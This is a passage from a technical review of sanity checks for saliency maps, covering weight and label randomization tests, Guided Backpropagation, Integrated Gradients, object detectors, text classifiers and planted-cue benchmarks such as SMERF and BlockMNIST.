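Cov(|xu|, |xv|) = m² × Var(|x|)

where m is the average size of a random gradient. The right-hand side is positive whenever some parts of the picture are brighter than others. Two maps can therefore share the outline of the bird even though they have no gradient information in common.

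Adebayo and colleagues multiplied each ImageNet photograph they tested by two unrelated sets of random numbers and compared the two products using all their measures. The photograph dominated both products, even when the random numbers changed drastically. They concluded that methods that approximate gradient times input might mostly return the input when the gradient looks noisy, as it tends to. The effect is strongest for handwritten digits, because their black background always scores zero and any network's map therefore has the shape of the digit.

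Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, isolated the effect by computing Integrated Gradients with and without the final multiplication by the difference between the input and the baseline. They ran the cascade on an Inception network. From the third stage onward, the maps looked random without the multiplication but still resembled the picture with it. Omitting the multiplication also roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomized maps.

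They recommend that users compute the map with and without the factor and compare the two. Dropping the factor keeps the photograph from showing up in the map, but it also means that Integrated Gradients loses its completeness.

An analyst can see more of the change by colouring positive and negative scores differently than by showing only their size. Even then, the analyst has to look with some care to notice that the colours have moved around within a familiar outline.

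### Why an untrained network can draw edges

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness, using no model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with attribution maps for images of a junco, corn and a terrier, and found that several maps were strikingly similar to it. Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the most similar maps, which also changed least under randomization. Someone who expects a bird's outline to matter may take the edges in these maps as confirmation.

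They used a very small network to show how edges can arise without learning. It slides one filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results:

l(x) = sum over all positions of ReLU(filter response)

The derivative of l with respect to a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect that pixel to active units (those with a response above zero). The gradient therefore depends on which nearby units are active, and the set of active units changes at an edge.

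For example, take a row of pixels with brightness 10, 10, 10, 1, 1, 1, and a filter that computes twice each pixel minus its left neighbour. If the row continues at the same brightness on both sides, the responses are 10, 10, 10, −8, 1, 1, so only the fourth unit is inactive. Each pixel feeds its own unit with weight 2 and the next unit with weight −1. Where both units are active, the gradient is 2 − 1 = 1. The third pixel loses the −1 because the next unit is inactive, and the fourth loses the 2 because its own unit is inactive. The gradients are

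1, 1, 2, −1, 1, 1

The bright half and the dark half get the same value, and the boundary stands out. Nobody trained this filter to find boundaries.

Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may happen in deeper networks. The derivation also doesn't explain why the plain gradient passed the tests in deep networks while Guided Backpropagation failed them, since the plain gradient highlights edges in this tiny network too. Some other difference between the two methods must account for the different results.

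### How Guided Backpropagation recovers the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, traced the difference to the rule that discards negative signals during the backward pass. They start with a network that has one layer of random filters, a ReLU, and a top layer of random weights that combines the responses into class scores.

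A patch of two pixels, (1, 0), is enough to show the idea. Suppose the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their responses to the patch are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so only the first two are active. Suppose also that the network contains two copies of each filter, one that adds to the class score with weight +1 and one with weight −1. The plain gradient adds up the active filters with these weights:

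(1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 0)

Guided Backpropagation drops the two terms with negative weights:

(1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0)

The result resembles the patch because it is an average of active filters, and a filter is active only if it points roughly the same way as the patch. In the plain gradient, positive and negative weights cancel out, so this resemblance is lost.

Nie and colleagues proved that in such a network, with enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image itself for every class. The plain gradient approaches pure noise. They estimate that for colour images, about a thousand 3 × 3 pixel filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. The filters need to be small. Even 70,000 units that each read the whole image produced a worse picture than 64 small filters.

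Trained weights are not random, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. For VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, Nie and colleagues argue that the trained filters let some image patches through, such as those with edges, and block others. Guided Backpropagation then recovers part of the image. The resulting map is cleaner than a copy of the photograph, but the filtering is nearly the same for every class.

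They tested this on 10,000 photographs by comparing the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The distance between the two maps was much larger for the plain gradient than for Guided Backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

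Their last experiment randomized parts of VGG-16. Randomizing the top layers hardly changed the Guided Backpropagation map. Randomizing only the first layer blurred it, and randomizing a middle layer left more of the background in the map. The map therefore depends on what the early layers have learned, so Guided Backpropagation is more than an edge detector. But the map mostly doesn't reflect how the network turns those early features into a decision.

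### How backward rules lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in a larger family of methods. They studied eight that send a modified score backward through the network instead of the ordinary gradient, including Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. In all of them except DeepLIFT, the maps did not depend on the parameters of the later layers. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input.

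Part of the explanation is a fact about matrices. Some of these rules amount to multiplying the score, layer after layer, by matrices with no negative entries. Suppose every layer divides its scores using

M = [2 1; 1 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. If all the evidence starts in one unit, the scores are (1, 0), then (2, 1), (5, 4) and (14, 13). If it all starts in the other unit, they are (0, 1), then (1, 2), (4, 5) and (13, 14). The two starting points had nothing in common, but after three layers the results would look almost identical on a rescaled heatmap.

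Sixt and colleagues describe this as a shrinking cone, because each multiplication squeezes the possible results into a narrower range of directions. In the limit, the product is a rank-1 matrix, which turns every input into a multiple of the same vector. The backward pass starts at the class score, so information from the top of the network goes through the most multiplications. If the two starting points above stood for "dog" and "cat", the map would hardly depend on which one the user chose.

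This argument doesn't cover every version of relevance propagation. The version that equals gradient times input on ReLU networks uses the ordinary gradient, including its negative values. Its main weakness under randomization is that the input image remains visible in the product. Accounts of the field now routinely describe the fault in the modified rules. Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy lists failed sanity checks as the typical result of altering the backward pass, with Guided Backpropagation as the example.

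### What a failure shows about feature content

If a method gives the same map for two networks, readers can't use the map to answer questions on which the networks differ. A trained bird classifier, for example, has learned to treat certain colours, textures or shapes as signs of a bird, while a random network has not. If the method fails completely and gives the same map for both, the map can't show which of these features the classifier uses or where they are in the image.

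Adebayo and colleagues give a medical example. They used Guided Backpropagation to make two maps of one skeletal X-ray, one from an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from such X-rays and the other from the same network with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. The random network had learned nothing about bones or age, so crisp bone outlines in the map are not evidence that the trained network measures the shape of the bones, though a radiologist might read them that way.

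The failure leaves open whether the network uses the shape of the bones or something else in the image. An edge detector marks a junco's beak whether or not the classifier used it, so a map that highlights the beak in the same way is not evidence that the classifier did. The failure also doesn't show that the network relies on edges, because the outlines can come from the picture and the method's backward rule.

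A map that fails may still contain some information about the network. Adebayo and colleagues note that it might reflect the architecture, meaning how the layers connect, since even untrained convolutional networks process images in useful ways. They recommend such maps only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. In the label test, a network that has memorized random labels still has to use the strokes to tell one digit from another, so a map that highlights the strokes may still mark the right location.

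Partial failures need a correspondingly narrow reading. When the outline survives in an Integrated Gradients map but the signs do not, the outline is poor evidence of what the network learned, while the signs do depend on its weights. And dependence on the weights is a low bar. The plain gradient clears it and still leaves out the feature content. (Researchers also dispute how much either result proves about a method in general.)

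### Object detectors

An object detector finds each object in a picture, draws a box around it and labels it, so one can make a map for the label or for any side of the box. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied both randomization tests to detectors. For the weight test, they used three detectors trained on a large set of everyday photographs: Faster R-CNN, SSD and the more recent EfficientDet-D0. They paired each detector with Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both methods, and randomized the weights in steps of 25%, starting from the last layers.

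They scored each combination of detector and method by eye on 15 images. A combination lost points if, for example, the randomized detector's map looked like an edge detector's output, and gained points if the map's texture changed. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7, the maximum, with every method, and SSD scored 5 with every method. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with Integrated Gradients and 1 with Guided Backpropagation, whether or not they added SmoothGrad.

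Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that success depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. However, EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLU units, so Guided Backpropagation never discards negative signals and behaves like the plain gradient. Its good score on this detector supports a different explanation, that the altered backward rule causes the failure.

Randomizing the weights of Faster R-CNN produced maps with a checkerboard pattern. The grid shifted across the image as the weights changed, but SSIM remained high because the checkerboards resembled one another, a similarity unrelated to the object.

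The scoring is also generous. All twelve combinations earned a point for a change in the range of raw scores, which is easy to miss when every heatmap is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The paper reports the outcome inconsistently. In the results section, every method passes the weight test, but the conclusion says that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests.

Padmanabhan and colleagues report the label test only for a version of the SSD object detector trained to find marine debris. They trained one copy on random labels and noisy box positions until it fitted them well. For every method they tried, its maps differed from those of the properly trained copy, though for some objects they differed only in texture and intensity. They suggest running the test separately for each class, since a method's maps might depend on the labels for one kind of object and hardly at all for another.

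### Text classifiers

Unlike an image, a sentence has no outline that could show through a map. Kokhlikyan and colleagues examined how this affects the weight test, using BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They randomized its weights from the top layer down and computed Integrated Gradients for sentences such as "it is such a fantastic movie", again with and without multiplying by the input's difference from the baseline.

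This time the multiplication made little difference. Once the top layer was random, the token scores looked arbitrary in both versions, and their median cosine similarity to the original scores was close to zero. (Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of scores are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.) The scores also looked quite different when the model had trained on random labels.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the contrast with images partly to summing the scores within each token's embedding vector, since positive and negative terms tend to cancel when the gradients are random. The numbers in the vector also vary little and do not form a visible pattern the way the pixels of a bird do. This explanation may not hold for maps that combine the scores with a norm, because then nothing cancels.

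They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images. Part of that difference may come from their choice of measures, SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text, because cosine similarity drops when scores change sign at random. When they applied signed rank correlation to the image maps, the correlation also fell to about zero after they randomized the last layer, with or without the multiplication. By that measure, images and text behave much alike. The averages also cover only ten examples of each kind.

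## How much does passing or failing a randomization test prove?

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presented a short version of the weight test before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* was published. It concluded that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained networks, both visually and quantitatively. Two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients soon disputed this conclusion, and later critics questioned the design of the test.

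### Signs and black pixels

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, blamed two choices in the short paper's analysis: ranking the pixels of handwritten digits by the absolute values of their scores, and using a black baseline. With that baseline, black pixels always score zero, and they make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image. The maps of any two networks therefore share these zeros, which all land at the bottom of both rankings.

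Two saliency maps can be highly correlated because they share many zeros, even if they disagree about the order of the remaining pixels. Suppose an image has ten pixels, and eight are black and score zero in the maps from two networks. If both maps rank the other two pixels above these but in opposite orders, the Spearman correlation between the maps is about 0.98.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 digits. With absolute values and all the pixels, the correlation stayed close to 1. When they left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4 as soon as the top layer was randomized. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero even with the black pixels included, because the zeros rank between the negative and positive scores instead of below all the others. The remaining 0.4 comes from the digit's brightness. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers gave an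 average correlation of 0.424.

They also point out that rescaling each heatmap hides how the sum of the scores shrank towards zero as they randomized the network.

*Sanity Checks* partly answered this objection by reporting both signed and absolute correlations. The objection is also narrow, since Sundararajan and Taly tested only Integrated Gradients on digits and did not claim that its maps are trustworthy. They acknowledged that people look at pictures rather than numbers, and that nobody yet knew how viewers interpret the difference between maps from trained and randomized models.

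### Can the choice of task cause a failure?

A saliency method could fail a randomization test even if it described both the trained and the random network correctly. When an image contains only a handwritten digit, the trained network should use the digit, and the random network may respond to it too, so the two maps could match. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this may explain some of the failures, perhaps even on ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centred object.

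They describe the problem as confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the test uses. Their remedy is to average over tasks:

Λ(x) = sum over tasks t of (map from the network trained on t − map from a random network) × P(t | x)

Here P(t | x) is the probability of task t given the picture x. If Λ(x) is not zero, the choice of network affects the map.

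For one new task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. For another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify which shape, if any, had been added, and another learned to identify the digit, each with 99% accuracy. They also placed pairs of photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the correct label. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy.

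The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed. In the espresso example, maps from a random network and from a network not trained on the pairs highlighted both photographs, while maps from the trained network highlighted only the espresso.

The evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, and the averaged criterion is lenient. Yona and Greenfeld accept that Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same map for an ordinary digit classifier and a random network. The method still passes on ordinary digits because the half-digit task adds a difference to the sum, but that difference doesn't help someone explain the ordinary classifier.

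The results also fit what Nie and colleagues found, that Guided Backpropagation depends on the early layers and hardly on the later ones. Yona and Greenfeld designed their tasks so that training would change the early layers. Still, the photograph pairs are evidence that the method can locate the relevant object when a picture contains two. Its failures on standard tasks therefore don't prove that its maps are always wrong about place. (Even the correct espresso map leaves open whether the network detected the cup or the colour of the coffee.)

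### Noise gets the best score

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from two tests that give conflicting results for Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. Both methods do badly when researchers randomize the network from the top down. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions each map ranked highest, both methods identified the regions that mattered to the prediction much better than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients did. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, likewise report that Guided Backpropagation beat Integrated Gradients at finding pixels whose removal lowers the class score, although they tuned the layer only for Guided Backpropagation.

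Part of the explanation is the similarity measure. For two patches A and B of the maps, SSIM is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is a patch's average score, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the second factor becomes C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). With variances of 0.05 and C₂ = 0.001, this is about 0.01, compared with 1 for identical patches.

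A method that ignored the network and returned new random numbers every time would get a nearly perfect result on a randomization test. Measuring similarity with rank correlation doesn't fix this, because unrelated random rankings also have a correlation of about zero. The problem matters for real methods because the gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise. Low similarity between the maps from before and after randomization may mean that the method follows the network closely, or only that its maps are noisy.

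### Some similarity is correct

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should often stay similar after partial randomization. In a network g(φ(x)), let φ be the lower part, which keeps its trained weights, and g the upper part, which is randomized. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization.

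They illustrated this with VGG-16, randomizing everything above layer 12 and computing relevance propagation maps with five random seeds. With every seed, the maps marked a lake surface and a patch of grass as unimportant, while the outlines of a fish and a golf ball stayed visible.

Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain important. A theorem by Binder and colleagues covers a single unit with equal numbers of strong and weak inputs. If every strong input is at least ten times as large as any weak one, and random weights give the strong inputs a positive total, the weak inputs have at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. If the strong inputs are only twice as large, the limit is about 15%. For whole networks, the evidence comes from example maps.

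Some networks, such as ResNet-34, have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, the network's 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals. The map barely changed, as a faithful map should if the network still behaves in much the same way.

They conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but that the size of the effect shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass. They accept the principle behind *Sanity Checks*, that changing a model's weights and behaviour should also change its explanations. Their argument also doesn't settle the doubts about Guided Backpropagation. Nie and colleagues found that its maps for two different classes were nearly the same in a fully trained network, where leftovers from randomization can't be the reason. The method may be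 good at finding features that matter to almost any classifier built on the same lower layers, but poor at showing which of them favoured the chosen class.

### Proposed repairs

Binder and colleagues suggest repairing the test by comparing maps only at pixels to which the lower layers respond, or by removing whatever passes through the skip connections before comparing. Both repairs would have to be adapted to each architecture, so the test would lose much of its simplicity. They also suggest that randomizing from the bottom up might work better, because it destroys the strong signals first.

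Hedström and colleagues proposed two other versions of the test. The first computes maps for many slightly noisy copies of the input and averages them before measuring similarity, so that noise in a method's maps improves its score less. For the plain gradient, this amounts to testing SmoothGrad.

The second version randomizes the whole network at once and checks whether the map becomes more complex, measured by the entropy of its scores, which is higher when they are spread more evenly over many values. The idea is that a trained network should produce a more orderly map than a random one. This needs no similarity measure such as SSIM and avoids the problem of information left over in the lower layers, but an orderly map can still be unfaithful, for example by highlighting the wrong object.

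*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations behind the maps rather than the maps themselves. It represents a backward pass as a probability distribution over paths from the output to the input, and measures the distance between two networks' distributions. This distance separates trained networks from randomized ones even where their heatmaps look alike. The method's calculation therefore depends on the weights, but a person who sees only the heatmap can't see that difference.

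### A method built to pass

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, address a fault in gradient times input. For a handwritten 3, the maps for "3", "5" and "7" all show the 3, and many pixels score highly for several labels at once. Their method makes the labels compete, so a pixel keeps its positive score for the chosen label only if no other label gives it a higher one, and keeps its negative score only if no other label gives it a lower one. All other pixels are set to zero.

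Suppose a pixel scores 0.4 for "3", 0.6 for "5" and 0.1 for "7". It supports "5" more than "3", so it disappears from the map for "3". This comparison makes sense if the scores for each label add up to that label's output, as they do exactly for gradient times input in ReLU networks without added constants. For the large classifier VGG-19, Gupta and Arora found that the totals were roughly proportional to the outputs.

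With competition between labels, the map goes almost blank if the gradients are random. Every label is then equally likely to have the highest or lowest score at a pixel, so with 1,000 labels, the chosen one has the highest score at about one pixel in a thousand and the lowest at about one more. Gupta and Arora saw this in VGG-19 whichever layer they randomized. In a trained network, the chosen label's score is usually much higher than the others, so enough pixels remain to form a recognisable map.

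The competition between labels makes sense because the decision depends on differences between class scores, and the filter removes evidence that supports another label more. But the values that remain are the same gradient-times-input scores as before. If those scores couldn't show whether the network detected a curve or a dark gap in the 3, removing other scores around them won't reveal it.

Passing the test is also easy. An edge detector that returned a blank image whenever the network's confidence was below 50% would pass, because its output would change completely when someone randomized the network. Yet for confident predictions, it would draw the same edges whatever the network had learned. The entropy-based repair could make the opposite mistake with Gupta and Arora's method, because it would count a nearly blank map, which is less complex than the original, as a failure.

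### The test in 2026

In *FedXCrop*, a study of crop diseases, Saini, Manikandan and Omana (2026) used the weight test to decide how far to trust their maps. They trained a classifier that identified the plant and its disease from photographs of leaves with 99.4% accuracy. They then randomized its weights from the top layer down and measured the rank correlation between the resulting maps and the originals on 40 apple-leaf images.

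For Grad-CAM, the correlation with the original map was 0.39 when only the final classifier was randomized, and 0.15 to 0.18 once the middle and early layers were randomized too. For SmoothGrad, it was 0.75 after the classifier alone and 0.81 after the next block, and fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when the randomization went deeper. The rise from 0.75 to 0.81 shows that these figures are rough, since randomizing more of the network shouldn't make the map more like the original.

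The result changed how Saini and colleagues interpreted SmoothGrad's success at locating diseased tissue. Its highest-scoring pixel fell on diseased tissue in 62% of images, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM and about 16% by chance. But diseased spots stand out in colour and texture, so a method that mostly follows the image might also find them. The researchers therefore advise against showing SmoothGrad maps to practitioners as evidence of what the model learned.

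That caution is sensible, but Saini and colleagues also say that image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map, regardless of what the classifier learned. The correlation was high at stages where the lower layers still had their trained weights, and Binder and colleagues showed why some similarity should remain there. Saini and colleagues also used absolute gradients, which hide changes of sign. Their figures show that SmoothGrad depends little on the last layers, so its maps are poor evidence of how the network chose between diseases.

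Cosine similarity can mislead even more than rank correlation. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) built a small medical image classifier that scores 196 patches of an image and averages them to get its output, so the patch scores form a built-in map. He compared this map with other methods before and after randomizing all the weights, using 28 images. One of the other methods, RISE, hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. The overlap in the last column is the share of the top 10% of patches that stayed there after randomization, which would be about 0.10 by chance.

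| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

RISE looks almost unaffected by randomization when measured by cosine similarity, but it keeps none of its original ranking by the other two measures. The results differ because cosine similarity doesn't subtract the average score. For example, the maps (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) and (1.02, 1.01, 1.00) rank their patches in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.9999. Any smooth map without negative scores has this problem.

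For this reason, Angelakis warns against relying on cosine similarity alone. He also calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive method by every measure, but by his own figures the built-in map and RISE both have lower rank correlations and lower overlaps. Which method looks most sensitive therefore depends on the measure.

### What a result can rule out

Failing a randomization test disqualifies a method from uses such as debugging only when the trained and randomized networks behave differently and their maps still look the same in the form people will use. A failure after randomizing one layer proves less if skip connections have kept the output nearly the same, so researchers should check how much both the output and the map changed.

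A pass shows only that something about the network affects the map. It doesn't establish faithfulness, since random noise also passes, or feature content, even when the method accurately divides up the output. For example, Integrated Gradients gives the map (1, 1) for both of the earlier two-pixel models, a + b and 2ab. If randomization turned either model into a − b, the map would become (1, −1), so the method would pass for both. Its maps still wouldn't show which model adds the pixels and which needs both to be bright.

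## Do the maps reveal a cue that was planted in the model?

We can tell whether a map is right only if we know what the model uses. A planted-cue test provides that knowledge, while randomizing the model's weights doesn't. The experimenter builds or trains a model to rely on a particular cue, then checks whether the map marks that cue.

The usual alternative is to compare the map with a region that people have marked. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) uses a baseball bat to show how this can go wrong. A network trained to recognise photographs that contain a bat might rely on the bat itself, or on the hitter and the glove that tend to appear with it. If it relies on the hitter and the glove, a correct map will not highlight the bat and will score badly against an outline of the bat, while a map that wrongly highlights the bat will get a perfect score.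 Human annotation is therefore least reliable when the model uses a shortcut, which is when people most need the map.

### Making sure that the model uses the cue

A model may ignore a cue that was added to its training pictures. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that prints a small timestamp in the corner. A network could learn to diagnose cancer from the timestamp, but it could also learn to recognise tumours and ignore the timestamp, in which case a map that doesn't highlight the timestamp is correct.

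Their solution is to make the rest of the picture less useful. Before adding the cue, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With two classes, a model that ignores the cue can then expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

If r is 0.8, a model using only the original pictures can get at most 80% of the labels right. If r is 0.5, the labels are random and nothing in the original pictures predicts them. Zhou and colleagues then add a cue, such as a watermark, to every picture whose new label is positive. A model that gets 95% of new pictures right must be using the watermark.

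A model may also use the absence of a watermark. Suppose positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. The model can recognise a negative picture by the empty strip at the top, so a map that highlights that strip is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept scores anywhere a cue could have appeared, and criticise earlier tests for not doing so. One of these, Yang and Kim's *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), compared maps between pairs of models and found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight features of little importance. Zhou and colleagues object that part of this test requires a high score for an object merely because it is correlated with the label, although the model could have relied on the background alone.

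### Letters and boxes

In most of their tests, Kim and colleagues use black images of 64 × 64 pixels instead of photographs. Each image in this benchmark, SMERF, has up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Any of the objects can be missing, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. They choose a rule, label the images by it, train a convolutional network on them, and then test the network on new images of each combination. Some combinations differ by only one object, so the tests show which objects change the network's output. Every network was at least 90% accurate on every combination its rule covered, and usually close to 100%.

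Two of their seven rules are simple, because they depend on one object. One network reads the letter, and another reports whether the large box is present. The other five rules are complex. One requires both boxes, for example, and another works like this:

- If the large box is present, answer 1 if the small box is present too, and 0 if it isn't.
- If the large box is missing, answer 0 for an A and 1 for a B.

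Under this rule, the letter matters only when the large box is missing.

They measured the share of each map's total score that fell on the relevant objects, and counted more than half as a success. The more common measure is how well the highest-scoring pixels overlap with the relevant object, which can hide high scores on irrelevant ones. In one of their examples, each pixel of the relevant object scores 1 and each pixel of an irrelevant object scores 0.8. The overlap is perfect, although about a quarter of the total score is on the irrelevant object.

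With the simple rules, most methods put more than half of their total attribution on the right object on average. The exceptions included SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient, even though the plain gradient passes the randomization tests. All the methods did worse when the image contained an irrelevant object, and part of the attribution moved to that object although the network's rule hadn't changed.

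The complex rules lowered the average for every method. Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT only just reached one half, and Grad-CAM fell further. The one clear success was a version of relevance propagation that passed on every combination Kim and colleagues counted for the rule that requires both boxes. For the rule with the letter as a fallback, the hardest images contained the large box and a B but no small box. The network outputs 0 for these images because of the box, but most methods gave the letter a higher share. Thirteen of the fifteen variants did worst on these images, and every variant's worst result was below one half.

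Some of this may come from how Kim and colleagues define the right answer. Suppose the network outputs 1 for the B alone, 0 for the large box alone, 0 for both together, and 0.5 for a blank image, which the rule doesn't cover. Adding the letter first raises the output by 0.5, and adding it after the box changes nothing, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. Adding the box lowers the output by 0.5 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, so its value is −0.75. If the blank image gave 0 instead, the values would be 0.5 and −0.5, and the letter would look as important as the box. A Shapley method can therefore be correct by its own definition and still give the letter a large score. But someone who takes the bright letter to mean that changing it would change the answer will be wrong about this image.

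The maps also did little to show which rule a network had learned. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object in the example images for all seven networks. In one image, the large box looked like the most important object even for the network that uses only the letter. When both boxes are present, even exact Shapley values can't distinguish a network that requires both from one that requires either, just as they can't distinguish a + b from 2ab.

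Larger networks gave similar results. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the lowest scores fell further, to far below one half for every method even with the simple rules. They regard a method's performance on SMERF as a rough upper bound on how well it will do in practice.

### Regions that cannot matter

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, made it impossible for parts of the input to affect the output, rather than planting a cue. In their DiFull test, four photographs form a 2 × 2 grid, but each passes through the network separately and gets its own class scores. The scores for the top-left photograph therefore can't depend on the other three, and any attribution to those three must be wrong. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, to catch methods that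 highlight anything resembling that class. Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps with each method, using photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence.

Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class because it averages the gradient over the whole grid before multiplying by the feature map. Suppose there is one position per photograph and a filter responds with 5 to each of two dogs. The derivative of the top-left dog's score is 1 at its own position and 0 at the other three, which averages to 0.25. Grad-CAM then gives both dogs 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. Multiplying each response by its own derivative would have given 5 and 0. Layer-CAM, a related method, skips the averaging and doesn't have this problem.

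This is an unambiguous error of localisation, but the setting is artificial. Many classifiers average over the feature map just before computing the class scores. The derivative of a class score is then the same at every position of the last layer, so Grad-CAM's averaging doesn't change it. Rao and colleagues got very similar results when they cut fewer connections, but that version still gave each photograph its own class scores.

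RISE also did poorly, because it raises the score of a pixel that can't affect the output whenever a random mask leaves that pixel visible together with pixels that can.

The gradient methods were nearly perfect, which was to be expected because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. When Rao and colleagues left the four photographs connected, the same methods put positive scores almost as often outside the relevant photograph as inside it. Some of the scores outside it may be correct, since a dog in one photograph can raise the model's score for another breed of dog elsewhere in the grid. Blurring the Integrated Gradients map brought most of the positive score into the right photograph, so the noisy map did contain rough information about location. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull can't show whether the scores within the right photograph are on the right pixels.

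Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, left all the connections in place and relied on training. Each image in their BlockMNIST data has a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top or bottom half, chosen at random, and the same meaningless pattern of lines in the other half. The networks classified 99.99% of new images correctly, and blacking out the pattern changed almost none of their answers, yet the gradient maps highlighted both the digit and the pattern.

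Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps were highlighting places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. When they trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top, the gradient maps highlighted the digit and left the pattern dark.

A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose an input has ten positions, and one of the first five contains 1 or −1 while all the rest are zero. The class is the sign of that number, so the following model is always right:

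f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

If the signal is at the third position, the gradient is 1 at the first five positions and 0 at the last five. It shows where a signal can occur, but not where it did. Shah and colleagues prove that the same pattern can arise in a network with one layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinitely many units. For data of this kind, there is a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin and has an equally large gradient wherever the signal could have been.

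The linear model's gradient correctly measures sensitivity, because a signal at any of the five positions would change the output. It misleads only a reader who wants to know what produced this particular output. Multiplying the gradient by the input would mark only the third position. This is less certain to help with BlockMNIST, where the meaningless pattern isn't black and so doesn't automatically score zero.

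When Shah and colleagues trained networks to resist small adversarial changes to the input, however, the gradient maps highlighted only the digit. The clarity of a gradient map therefore depends on the network's training as well as on the method. Kim and colleagues confirmed that such training improved gradient maps for their simple rules, but every method still did worse on the complex rules.

### Watermarks, blur and hidden triggers

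Black images with white boxes are very different from the images most classifiers process. Zhou and colleagues used photographs of pairs of bird species that are easy to confuse. They assigned the labels at random, then altered part of every positive picture by blurring it, changing its brightness, shifting its hue, adding noise to it, or stamping a watermark on it. They trained 100 networks, 70% of which reached an accuracy above 95%. For these networks, nearly all of the attribution should fall within the region that the alteration could affect.

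None of the five methods tested did this consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its total score in the right region when that region covered 40% of the picture. Random scores would have put 40% there. The methods also marked the watermark's region more reliably when the watermark was present than when its absence was the evidence. That fits a network that detects the watermark and outputs "negative" by default, but it means the maps for negative pictures gave little hint that the missing watermark was the reason.

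The results depended heavily on the kind of cue. As a network's accuracy rose during training, it must have relied more and more on the planted cue, but only SHAP's maps of watermarks showed a clear and steady increase. SHAP was also better at marking large watermarks than small ones, although people need the most help with cues that they can't easily see. (Zhou and colleagues planted cue words in text as well, with similarly mixed results.)

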